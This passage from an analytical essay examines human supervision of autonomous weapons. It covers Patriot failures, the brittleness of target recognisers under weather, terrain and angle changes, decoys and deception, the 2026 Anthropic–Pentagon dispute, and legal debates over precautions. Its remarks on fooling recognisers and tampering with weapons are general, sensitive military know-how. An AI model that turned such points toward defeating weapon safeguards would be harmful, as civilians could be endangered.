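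Identical weapons also share their faults. Every Patriot system running the software used at Dhahran would have failed to track an incoming Scud after about 20 hours of continuous operation. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one.

A human who approves each shot restores slack to the system, because one bad attack does not lead automatically to the next. Scharre likens this person to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. A supervisor who can only veto provides less slack, and none if the weapon fires faster than the supervisor can react. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), suggests, however, that teams of humans and machines would not be enough to prevent accidents. Operators can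 miss interactions that are missing from their mental picture of the system, as they did at Three Mile Island.

The main evidence on the other side comes from high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous systems with few accidents through skilled staff, constant attention to possible failure and a habit of learning from near misses. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme that controls the design, materials, manufacture and testing of its submarines. By 2003 the Navy had lost only one more, the USS Scorpion, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

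Scharre doubts that others could copy this. Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents, and he thinks it would be effectively impossible to apply the same rigour to every autonomous weapon in many countries. Even nuclear weapons have not always received such care. In 2007 an American bomber crew flew across the country without knowing that six nuclear weapons were aboard.

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. SUBSAFE shows that people can make accidents much rarer, and Perrow claims that they cannot eliminate them. Knowing that accidents are inevitable also gives a commander little guidance, because they could happen once a week or once a century. Perrow recommends comparing the harm a system could do with the cost of the alternatives. On that test, the case for a ship's defensive gun that its crew can disable by hand is reasonable, and much stronger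 than the case for a long-range drone that nobody can recall.

It is also doubtful that armies would make the effort. A navy has strong reasons to check every weld carefully in a submarine that carries a hundred people. It has less reason to take such care with a munition that it expects to destroy on its first flight, even though a faulty one also puts people in danger.

### What war does to the evidence

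Even excellent peacetime evidence loses value when fighting starts, because crews use weapons in new ways. At Dhahran, they kept a Patriot, designed as a mobile system, in one place and running for four days. The Army also modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each version had a shorter track record than the one before. More testing would have delayed these updates further, and the version that corrected the clock already arrived a day late.

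Repairs can also change a weapon. Technicians at Lohatla fixed a jammed gun while the guns beside it were firing. Lekota called this a normal drill, and the board did not blame the technicians. But mechanics at a front line may have to use whatever parts they can find, which makes the repaired weapon slightly different from the one that passed the tests.

War can also keep new evidence from reaching the engineers. Patriot had no built-in data recorder in 1991, and American commanders refused to attach external ones because they understandably feared that the recorders might shut the system down. The Army therefore had less information about its own batteries and learned of the drift from Israeli recordings.

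The rule of three assumes that inputs arrive by chance, but an enemy can choose them. If one input in ten million makes a weapon misbehave, 30,000 random trials will almost certainly miss it, and in ordinary use it may never matter. An enemy who discovers that input can send it every day. Scharre lists hacking, false signals and tricks that exploit a weapon's predictable reactions as ways to make a weapon misbehave. Cutting the radio link does not make a weapon safe from tampering, because malicious software can also get in during maintenance.

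Finally, no army can rehearse against software that its enemy keeps secret. Scharre compares this problem to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes. Investigators still disagree about the causes, but automated trading programs at least made the fall worse by reacting to one another. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices drop too quickly. Two hostile swarms would have no outside authority to stop them, so each side would have to build in its own limits.

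The most dependable safeguards still work when the main system goes wrong. An end-stop keeps a gun within its arc even if its software or gearbox malfunctions, and a small magazine limits the damage from any fault. A separate timer can cut a munition's power even if its main computer has crashed. Forces can also install new software in stages, so that a fault in it does not affect every weapon at once. They can insist that manufacturers report failures to every customer, which might have led South Africa to inspect its pins before October 2007.

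## Recognition that holds up in unfamiliar conditions

A munition with a reliable timer and a working stop button can still attack a combine harvester if its recogniser, the software that compares sensor measurements with the target profile, mistakes the harvester for a tank. In older weapons, engineers wrote the profile as a set of rules, such as the flight paths that Patriot treated as those of a missile. Newer recognisers usually learn the profile from examples. They can become very accurate in conditions that resemble the examples and still be brittle, which means that they fail abruptly, often without warning, in conditions that don't.

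### From an image to a match

A recogniser works in two stages, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of recognition by imaging radar. It first finds the places in a large image that may contain a target (detection), then identifies what is at each place (classification).

Engineers build a classifier by training a neural network on thousands of labelled images. The network turns each image into a list of numbers and uses them to calculate a raw score for each class, such as tank, truck or car. The training program then adjusts the network's settings to raise the score of the correct class. After many rounds, the correct class usually scores highest. Because the labels don't specify which features make something a tank, the network may come to rely on the turret, or on the mud that happened to surround most of the tanks in the training images.

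A common last step converts the raw scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent:

confidence in a class = e^(score of that class) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

If the network's confidence in the label "tank" exceeds a threshold, say 90 per cent, the weapon treats the object as a match. The invented scores below show how this can go wrong with an object that was not in the training data.

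| Object in view | Score for tank | Score for truck | Score for car | Confidence in "tank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 5 | 2 | 1 | 94% |
| Combine harvester | 1 | −2 | −3 | 94% |

The harvester scores much lower than the tank on every class, but the confidence is identical because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. A confidence of 94 per cent means that the object resembles a tank far more than it resembles a truck or a car, not that it has a 94 per cent chance of being a tank. Engineers can adjust the figure until it matches how often the recogniser is right in tests, but the match may not last under other conditions. They can also add a class for "other" objects, which helps most with the kinds of object they thought to include.

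### One thousand vehicles

Military vehicles are usually rare among the objects a weapon scans, so even a small change in error rates can make most alerts false. Suppose a recogniser scans 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. It finds 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, so about half of its alerts are false. If the weapon then moves to a region with unfamiliar farm machinery and the rate of false flags rises to 6 per cent, about three-quarters of its alerts will be false, even if it still finds 95 per cent of the military vehicles.

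| | Familiar region | New region |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 0.95 × 20 = 19 | 0.95 × 20 = 19 |
| False alerts | 0.02 × 980 ≈ 20 | 0.06 × 980 ≈ 59 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 49% | 24% |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 98% | 94% |

A fall in accuracy from 98 to 94 per cent, which would alarm few commanders, means the supervisor has to stop 39 more attacks than before to keep the number of wrongful ones from rising. At the illustrative time budget's 22 seconds per decision, checking all the alerts takes 29 minutes instead of 14. The supervisor may not realise that the recogniser has got worse, since twice as many alerts could also mean that more enemy vehicles have arrived.

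Raising the threshold would remove some false alerts, but the system would also miss more real targets. Engineers would need labelled images from the new region to choose the new threshold well, and they may have none at the start of a campaign.

### The vehicle or the ground around it

The clearest recent measurements of brittleness come from radar. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested recognition systems on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and neural networks now identify the vehicle correctly in about 99 per cent of images. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicles and left only a narrow frame of ground around each one. A network trained on these frames named the missing vehicle 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Researchers had warned since 2004 that the ground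 in MSTAR images reveals which vehicle is present, because the same background appears in the training and test images.

Shaya then used ATRNet-STAR, a newer and larger dataset that covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of surroundings. The networks were trained on images from sandstone and bare soil, and their accuracy collapsed on images from a factory, a town and woodland.

| What the network saw | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
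|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle, with most of the background removed | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Removing most of the background improved the network's accuracy in the new scenes, but only to 31 per cent, so the background explains just part of the failure. A weapon would probably do better than these figures suggest, because telling 40 models of car, van and truck apart is harder than telling a tank from a bus. The fall is still alarming, because a developer who tested only in the familiar scenes would have seen 96.8 per cent accuracy and found no reason to worry.

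The angle of view also affects recognition. When Shaya trained networks on images from some angles and tested them at others, accuracy averaged 57 per cent if the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Covering more angles with the same total number of images did not help. This is a problem for a loitering munition, which may circle at one angle and then see its target from increasingly steep angles as it dives.

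In another of the paper's experiments, most vehicle types had training images from the test angle and a few did not. The network identified only 9 per cent of vehicles of those few types, compared with 22 per cent when no type had such images. It assigned most of them to the better-covered types. If the same thing happens in weapons, adding more pictures of enemy vehicles to a recogniser's library could make the recogniser more likely to mistake a poorly covered civilian truck for an enemy vehicle. Engineers should therefore collect images of local civilian vehicles as carefully as images of enemy ones.

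### Weather, distance and the war in Ukraine

Rain, fog and snow make camera images less clear and reduce their contrast. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) reports that these conditions degrade the performance of both older detectors and those based on deep learning. Damage also changes a vehicle's outline, so the software may fail to identify a tank that has burned out or lost its turret. If a wreck still matches the target profile, the weapon could attack it while civilians are sheltering behind it.

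Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, tested how well vision-language models recognise partly hidden military vehicles. These models learn from enormous numbers of captioned pictures and can sort images into categories described in words, without training on examples of the task. The researchers showed them photographs of 18 types of vehicle and covered more and more of each picture with simulated snow, rain or solid bars. With about 80 per cent of the picture covered, one model's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points with bars, which leave whole pieces of the vehicle visible, and by 60 with rain, whose fine streaks break up every part of it.

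Extra training on military photographs raised another model's accuracy on clear pictures from 56 to 88 per cent. Averaged over all levels of snow, however, the model had kept 54 per cent of its clear-weather accuracy before this training and kept only 36 per cent after it. Van Woerden and colleagues describe this as a loss of robustness, which is right in relative terms. In absolute terms, the average accuracy in snow hardly changed:

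before extra training: 0.54 × 56% ≈ 30%

after extra training: 0.36 × 88% ≈ 32%

The extra training therefore helped little in snow, but anyone who looked only at the clear-weather score would have expected it to help a lot.

Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested a vision-language model on images of vehicles cropped from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. It classified 81 per cent correctly in the first video, 45 per cent in the second and 88 per cent in the third, a variation the researchers attribute to video quality. The same model had scored 81 per cent on the clear photographs of the 18 vehicle types. The tasks differed somewhat, but that score would have predicted the model's accuracy well for the first and third videos and very badly for the second.

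Finding a vehicle can be harder than identifying it. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on new military footage from France and Norway, some of it with snow or with objects partly hidden by trees. It scored them out of 100 on average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. The best detector scored about 29. On a stricter version, which also requires the box drawn around an object to fit closely, no detector reached 10 for small objects seen from the air.

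These detectors had never trained on military images, so their scores show how they perform off the shelf, not what an army could achieve with its own data. The detectors also lost some points for drawing boxes that left out a tank's gun barrel, an error that would matter little in combat. Liezenga and colleagues still conclude that training on military images is crucial. Extra training on civilian drone footage raised one detector's score for aerial views from 17.5 to 27.1 but lowered its score for ground-level views from 26.9 to 18.9.

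### What has improved

Recognisers have become better at handling imperfect pictures. Van Woerden and colleagues tested several families of vision-language models. The best of the original CLIP models, an early family, identified 35 per cent of the clear photographs. The largest newer model identified 88.5 per cent of them without any extra training, and averaged about 63 per cent across all levels of snow. Within each of the newer families, the larger models were also more robust.

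*SULAND v2* (2026), a study of detectors for surface landmines, found that larger models did not consistently keep more of their accuracy in new surroundings. The detectors' ranking also changed, so an army that bought the one that tested best on familiar ground might not get the best one for where it would fight.

Specialised training has not solved the problem either. Shaya repeated the radar tests with SARATR-X, which was trained on about 180,000 radar images. It relied on the background even more than a network first trained on ordinary photographs, and it identified only 17 per cent of vehicles in the new scenes. It is unclear which network is better, because SARATR-X scored slightly higher in the dataset's official tests, but it did badly in both sets of tests. The best published result on these scenes for a network using ordinary radar images was 34 per cent.

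A more promising approach is to make training data that looks like the place where the recogniser will work. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, used generative AI to produce labelled aerial images in the style of a new region. Detectors trained on these images performed 4 to 23 per cent better than detectors trained only on images from the original region. An army could do this before a war for any area it has photographed, but the images would show the streets before they were bombed.

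These methods widen the range of conditions in which a recogniser works, but none has removed brittleness, and the commander still has to know where that range ends. Alblas and colleagues point out that no test can cover every possible image because the number is practically unlimited. As a partial remedy, they had a vision-language model sort test images into groups and describe what each group has in common, such as the surroundings, so that engineers can see where a recogniser's errors cluster. The method identified some of the disturbances that the researchers had added to pictures of dogs. With military vehicles, its descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the researchers do not consider it ready to replace human testers.

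### Can a recogniser tell when it is lost?

Brittleness would be much less dangerous if a recogniser could detect unfamiliar conditions and refer the decision to its supervisor. One technique compares the numbers the network calculates for a new image with those for a reference set of familiar images. If the new image lies further from its neighbours than 99 per cent of the reference images do from theirs, the software flags it as an outlier.

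*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tried this with several copies of one radar classifier. On images like those in the reference set, the four copies it examined closely flagged between 1 and 2 per cent, roughly as intended. On 1,345 images from a slightly wider range of angles, one copy flagged about half and two others flagged around 90 per cent, although the copies classified vehicles very well on average.

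A supervisor would find it hard to act on such a warning. Whether an image counted as unfamiliar depended heavily on which copy of the software the weapon was running, and the classifier could handle many of the flagged images. If the weapon suspended its attack at every warning, it would be safe but nearly useless, and its operators would be tempted to turn the warning off. Simpler warnings may be more dependable. A munition can measure visibility, its own angle of approach and the size of the target in the image, and abort the attack when any of these falls outside the range that its developers tested. However, these checks would not detect an unfamiliar harvester when all three measurements were within that range.

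### The supervisor's view of the same picture

A supervisor who looks through the weapon's own camera is limited by the same fog and viewing angle as its software. Liezenga and colleagues class an object as small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels. At that size, a person may not be able to tell a tank from a lorry with a long load. The software also draws a box around the object and labels it "tank" before the supervisor has formed an opinion, which invites automation bias. Radar images are harder still, because they look nothing like photographs and take training to read.

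People do have an advantage when the background causes the error. A supervisor with a clear picture will recognise a bus in a muddy field, even if the recogniser has learned to associate mud with tanks. The human check is valuable in such cases, provided there is time for it.

In harder cases, the supervisor needs information that doesn't share the recogniser's weaknesses. A second drone could show the vehicle from the side, or an ordinary camera could supplement a thermal one. The display could also show the image for a few seconds before giving the software's answer. A second recogniser trained on the same pictures would add much less, for the same reason that agreement between two Patriot batteries was weak evidence in 2003.

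### Decoys and camouflage

Unlike weather, an enemy deliberately tries to cause recognition errors. Camouflage makes real targets look like their surroundings, and decoys make worthless objects look like targets. Both are old methods that also work on human observers. An enemy can also fool trained recognition software with features that a person would ignore, because the software may rely on patterns that have little to do with whether an object is a vehicle. Once an enemy finds a deception that works against one munition, they can use it against every other munition with the same software.

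An attack on a decoy in an empty field wastes a munition but harms nobody. The risk to civilians grows when a decoy stands near houses, or when fighters disguise their vehicles as civilian ones. It also grows if camouflage lets too many real targets escape and a commander responds by lowering the recogniser's threshold. False flags then increase, perhaps from 2 to 6 per cent, and most of the vehicles flagged by mistake are civilian.

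Engineers can harden a detector by training it on altered and obstructed images. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a detector for aerial images trained this way. In bad weather combined with deceptive patterns, its confidence stayed well above the usual detection threshold, while an unprotected detector's fell far below it. The hardened detector's confidence still dropped, and some attacks pushed it close to the threshold. The result covers only the deceptions the researchers tried, and an enemy would look for others.

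### Weapons that learn after deployment

A weapon that keeps learning while it is in use could handle battlefields that differ from its training data. It could adapt to new terrain within days, and to a new kind of camouflage before the next attack.

Learning during a mission is difficult because nobody marks each picture with the right answer, as a person does in training. If the weapon treated its own alerts as correct, it would learn to repeat its mistakes. In the new region of the earlier example, 59 of the 78 vehicles it flagged were civilian, so about three-quarters of its new examples of "military vehicle" would be wrong. An enemy could also deliberately feed it misleading examples.

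Learning in use would also undermine the other conditions. Tests of the original software would no longer show how the weapon behaves, two munitions from the same crate could start to behave differently, and a supervisor's knowledge of typical errors would go out of date even if no one had issued an update. States nevertheless dropped the Geneva draft's ban on unapproved changes to a weapon's mission parameters.

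It is safer to bring the recordings back, have people label them, retrain the recogniser and test the new version before anyone uses it. The tests have to cover the old conditions too, because retraining for one setting can easily damage performance in another, as happened with the detector that improved from the air and got worse from the ground. This process takes days or weeks, during which the enemy may change its camouflage again, and a commander in a hurry will feel the effects of waiting much more directly than the effects of a mislabelled tractor.

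### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, argued publicly, in part over whether AI was reliable enough for weapons. Anthropic's Claude models were the first frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose kind, on the US government's classified networks. In January the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use of them for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic would not agree to their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

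Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), writing that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said they needed guardrails that did not yet exist. He added that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable.

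The statement gave no test results. It was about general-purpose models in weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely, so it has little bearing on the small recognisers in today's munitions and does not clearly cover supervised autonomy. The measurements of vision-language models in snow and on Ukrainian video are consistent with the statement, though those models are much smaller than Claude.

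Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the department's side in a podcast reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He described a hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond and a laser that shoots down drones while soldiers sleep. These are strong examples because few civilians are likely to be in the line of fire and a person might not tell the targets apart any better than a machine. Michael said Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile case and for drone swarms. He found this unworkable because he could not predict every use over the next 20 years, so the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". He said Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted those terms. Anthropic disputed parts of his account.

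Michael's objection would also apply to the "if–then" exceptions that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose. It has some merit, since a supplier's contract is poorly suited to settling military doctrine. But developers can test a recogniser only for uses that somebody has described, so there is no evidence that it will be reliable in uses that nobody can predict.

On 27 February Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the government had relied on two laws. At a hearing in May, one appeals judge in Washington worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and another called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had treated unreliability as a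 reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but these judges suggested that it could justify the Pentagon in treating Claude as a risk.

The two courts reached opposite results. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. Her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), calls the government's record for its actions "slim". On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. The majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to doubt whether it could rely on Claude in military operations, given the limits built into the model and the dispute over its contract. That doubt was about a model that might decline a task, whereas Amodei had described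 one that might get it wrong. The dissenting judge did not think the law let the government blacklist a contractor for openly enforcing its restrictions. Lin's ruling remained in effect.

By then the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and 17 former national security officials supported the request. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

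Models improved during the year, but Vincent reported in DefenseScoop on 21 October that the two sides were still at an impasse over safety guardrails and unrestricted military use. Amodei objected to the systems of February 2026, so a later model could in principle overcome his objection if tests in bad weather, on new terrain and against deception showed that the model was reliable enough. The Pentagon's main argument, that the armed forces and not a supplier should decide how they use AI, does not depend on how reliable the models are.

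## How the conditions combine, and whether all are needed

A more reliable target recogniser would meet only one of the six conditions for supervision. The supervisor could still lack the time or the radio contact to stop the remaining mistakes. How often all six conditions are met at once depends on whether they tend to fail together.

### Six conditions at 90 per cent

The figures in this calculation and the next are illustrative. Suppose each condition holds in 90 per cent of engagements, and that the conditions are independent, meaning that when one fails the others are no more likely to fail than usual. Then:

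chance that all six hold = 0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

Each condition holds in most engagements, but at least one fails in nearly half of them. For all six to hold in 90 per cent of engagements, each would have to hold in about 98.3 per cent.

However, the conditions do not fail independently, because one event in war often damages several of them. Jamming can block the stop order, freeze the video, disrupt the weapon's navigation and shorten the time to decide. A surprise attack shortens that time further, alarms the crew and may bring vehicles that the recogniser was not trained on. An army that rushes a weapon into service tends to cut the training course, the component tests and the collection of local images, so its crews begin the campaign with three conditions already weak.

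Suppose that shared causes make every condition less likely to hold in hard engagements, which are one in five. Each condition holds 98 per cent of the time in routine engagements but only 58 per cent of the time in hard ones. Overall, each condition still holds 90 per cent of the time.

| | Independent failures | Shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| All six conditions hold | 53% | 72% |
| Three or more fail together | 1.6% | 10% |

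All six conditions hold together more often than before, because the failures are concentrated in fewer engagements. But engagements in which three or more conditions fail are about six times as common, and in the hard fifth of engagements all six hold only 4 per cent of the time. An army that tested its crews only in routine circumstances would find all six holding in 89 per cent of trials and would learn almost nothing about the hard fifth.

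### The errors that get through

A missing condition harms nobody if the weapon has chosen a lawful target. The harm comes when the machine errs and the supervisor misses it:

wrongful attacks = machine's error rate × share of errors the supervisor misses

Suppose the machine errs in 2 per cent of engagements and the supervisor catches 90 per cent of the errors. That leaves 2% × 10% = 0.2 per cent, or two wrongful attacks in every thousand engagements. If the machine's error rate stays the same but the errors cluster in situations where the supervisor catches only 40 per cent, 2% × 60% = 1.2 per cent remain, or twelve in every thousand. Fog could cause this by misleading the recogniser and hiding the target from the supervisor at the same time. A trial that planted its errors in clear pictures would measure the 90 per cent catch rate and so underestimate the number of wrongful attacks in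 fog.

In this formula, training, time, calm and a working means to stop the weapon determine what share of errors the supervisor catches, and the supervisor needs all four to catch any one error. Sound components and reliable recognition mainly determine how often the machine errs, although a faulty component can also disable the screen or the stop button. Strength in one group can therefore make up for weakness in the other. If the machine errs a sixth as often as before, in 0.33 per cent of engagements, a supervisor who catches only 40 per cent of errors still leaves uncaught errors in 0.2 per cent of engagements.

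This trade can fail, because people check a machine less carefully as it becomes more accurate. If engineers halve the machine's error rate from 2 to 1 per cent, but the supervisor then catches only 70 per cent of errors instead of 90, wrongful attacks rise from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of engagements. An army therefore has to retest the machine and supervisor together after every improvement.

### Weapons that come close

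Armed forces have decades of experience with supervised defences. A close-in gun on a ship shoots at missiles and aircraft that have got past the ship's outer defences. A vehicle protection system detects a rocket or missile heading for a tank and destroys it just before it hits. Aegis, the combat system on the USS Vincennes, works at much longer range.

| | Ship-defence gun | Vehicle protection system | Aegis |
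|---|---|---|---|
| Intended targets | Incoming missiles and aircraft | Rockets and missiles about to hit the vehicle | Missiles and aircraft at long range |
| Time for a veto | Often about six seconds | Often under a second | Seconds to minutes |
| Who else may be in danger | Crews of friendly aircraft | People standing near the vehicle | Airline passengers |

The six seconds are the reported time between detection and firing for several short-range air defence systems in automatic mode. The figure comes from *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study by the international relations scholars Bode and Watts. The supervisor in the earlier time budget needed 22 seconds to decide and press the button. A supervisor on a tank has even less time to use the veto, because a rocket fired from 100 metres away at 200 metres per second arrives in half a second. The engineer Mary Cummings, writing in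 Technology and Society, says that even someone paying perfect attention takes about half a second to act on a problem after seeing it.

These weapons are tolerable mainly because of the limits on their use. Few civilian objects fly like an anti-ship missile, so a gun that responds only to certain speeds and altitudes will seldom select a civilian object. The gun is fixed to the ship, and the ship's crew knows roughly what else is nearby and can disable the gun by hand. The crew can also confine automatic mode to the periods when it expects an attack.

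With these limits, the important human decision comes earlier, when there is time for it. Six seconds is too short to examine a missile properly, but an officer can spend ten minutes checking that no friendly helicopter is due before switching the gun to automatic, and can switch it back when a helicopter asks to land. A tank commander can likewise switch off automatic mode when infantry or civilians come close.

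The Pentagon's directive puts similar limits on its exemption for supervised defences. The 2012 version, quoted in *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), did not let these weapons select people as targets.

Aegis is a harder case because its long range brings airliners within reach. A loitering munition over a town has almost none of the gun's limits, so the protection those limits provide at sea has to come from its supervisor's veto. The ICRC warned in 2026 that armed forces were loosening the constraints on where they use autonomous weapons and what they use them against.

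### Control that exists on paper

Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a ban, wrote in 2020 that the older defences Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to stay within meaningful human control, because they shoot at munitions in fairly controlled surroundings and a human can override them.

Bode and Watts disagree. They catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least sixty states have operated, and examined five shootdowns in detail: the two by Patriot in 2003, Iran Air Flight 655, the Malaysian airliner destroyed over Ukraine in 2014 and the Ukrainian airliner destroyed over Tehran in 2020. They found that successive upgrades had gradually changed the operator's role from fighting with the weapon to watching it. Operators now have little to do for hours and then have to second-guess, within seconds, a process they no longer take part in. Russia's S-400 reportedly responds in nine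 or ten seconds and can engage 36 targets at once, which would leave an operator who tried to check them all less than a third of a second for each.

The law has done little to prevent this. Since 1987 an American statute has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences use lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied Patriot, thought a "warm body" at the controls was enough to satisfy the requirement in practice.

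Bode and Watts conclude that operators are sometimes "set up to fail", and that decades of using such systems have led states to treat nominal control as normal. They want a treaty to require that operators understand the situation and how the system selects targets, and that they can question the system's choices as well as abort an attack.

Bode and Watts have better evidence of how supervision fails than of how often it fails. They chose cases that ended in disaster, so the cases cannot show how often a supervisor prevented one. Patriot's record of two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements is alarming, but the sample is small. Much of their catalogue rests on manufacturers' publicity and press reports, and they acknowledge that secret rules of engagement may keep crews from using the automatic modes it lists. Some of the shootdowns are also weak evidence about supervised autonomy, because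 the captain of the Vincennes had to authorise the launch, and Bode and Watts think the battery in Tehran was probably in manual mode too.

The study establishes that a human at the console is poor evidence of human control. It is less convincing when it ranks the operator's role above limits on the weapon and its surroundings. If a gun fires after six seconds, better training would do little to help the operator use the veto, but a narrow target profile and a short period in automatic mode would still protect people. Limits can also fail. Patriot's target criteria were too broad for the war it was used in, which left the operators as the only protection.

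### Reasonable precautions or perfect ones

A defender of autonomous weapons can accept all this and still reject the six conditions as the right standard. Schmitt and Thurnher, who taught law at the US Naval War College, argue that the law of war doesn't require perfection from people or machines. It requires feasible precautions, which they interpret as those a reasonable attacker would take in the same circumstances.

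They give the example of a commander who could send a surveillance drone ahead to locate the enemy before launching an autonomous weapon. If the drone would measurably improve identification and the commander can spare it, the law requires its use. If the enemy would probably shoot it down for little gain, or if the drone could save more civilians elsewhere, the law does not require it. The law also allows some uncertainty about a target, but not so much that a reasonable attacker would hesitate.

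Demanding certainty before firing also leads to deaths. In May 1987 the American frigate USS Stark tracked an approaching Iraqi jet for about an hour, and the ship's captain decided not to engage. Two missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. The United States then gave its captains in the Gulf more freedom to fire, and the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner the following year. A rule designed only to prevent mistaken shootdowns would make deaths like those on the Stark more likely.

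This argument shows only that a missing condition does not by itself make an attack unlawful. A reasonable commander still has to weigh time and a working link in the legal assessment. Schmitt and Thurnher agree with the ICRC that the duty of precautions can rule out an autonomous weapon if a less harmful one is feasible. They add that launching becomes less reasonable the longer the weapon runs after the last human input, because its strikes become harder to anticipate. A commander who expects jamming should assume that the launch is probably the last chance to apply human judgement.

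The word "feasible" qualifies the duty to take precautions but not the ban on indiscriminate attacks, so a commander cannot excuse an indiscriminate attack by saying that a better check was not feasible.

### People make mistakes too

Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who does not exist. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and angry, and they decide mostly by intuition.

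Heller, an international lawyer, draws on a large body of experiments. Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues asked police officers to decide whether to shoot suspects who either had a gun or were surrendering. Anxious officers got almost 20 per cent of the decisions wrong, nearly twice the rate of calm ones, and the researchers inferred that the anxious officers shot about one surrendering suspect in five. In simulated combat with little sleep, Army Rangers and Navy SEALs suffered a greater mental decline than alcohol causes. In another set of experiments, Patriot operators reached different judgements about an aircraft when they received the same information in a different order, and misleading information influenced them more when it came early.

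The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Heller cites, points out that designers can build machines without the emotions that cloud a soldier's judgement. Schmitt and Thurnher draw on Arkin to suggest that a machine could also take risks no soldier should have to, such as holding its fire until somebody shoots at it. Waiting would remove much of the doubt about who is a fighter.

According to Heller, supervisors are subject to most human failings, and also to automation bias and fading attention. Heller expects combat to become too fast and swarms too complex for anyone to control, and thinks that removing people from combat decisions will eventually save civilians.

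The experiments are good evidence that having a human in charge does not guarantee lawful attacks, but they are weaker evidence against supervision. A supervisor far from the front is not in danger, and several of the six conditions exist to reduce the fatigue, fear and hurry that the experiments measured. The experiments also tested only people, so they cannot show whether people or machines do better.

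A fair comparison would give soldiers and the machine the same scenes. Suppose soldiers choose wrongly in 2 per cent of cases and the machine in 1 per cent. Researchers would need about 2,300 trials of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. An army could run that many in simulation, but the result would hold only in surroundings like those simulated.

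The comparison should also include a third option, the machine with a human supervisor. A supervisor who can only veto attacks cannot make the machine attack anyone, so human fallibility limits how much the supervisor helps but doesn't make the supervisor harmful. If the machine errs in 1 per cent of engagements and a mediocre supervisor catches 40 per cent of those errors, the error rate falls to 0.6 per cent.

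A mistaken veto can still be deadly when the weapon is protecting people. An article in War on the Rocks argues that a human in the loop sometimes makes a system work less well, as with ship defences that respond at superhuman speed. If a nervous operator stops the gun as a real missile approaches, the crew may die. The argument is persuasive for ship defence but much weaker for a munition that hunts trucks, because wrongly stopping an attack then usually means only a missed target.

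### Certifying the weapon in advance

In *Technology and Society*, Cummings proposes certification as an alternative to supervision. Before an attack, people would certify that the target is legitimate and under what conditions. They would also certify that the weapon can identify and engage the target better than a human would in similar circumstances. Manufacturers and armed forces would have to prove this through rigorous testing to international standards. Cummings would also end American manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

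Heller supports the idea because it moves the decision away from the fighting. Engineers and commanders can take their time, consult others and consider alternatives, none of which a supervisor can do in six seconds. The officer who checks for helicopters before switching on the gun has the same advantages.

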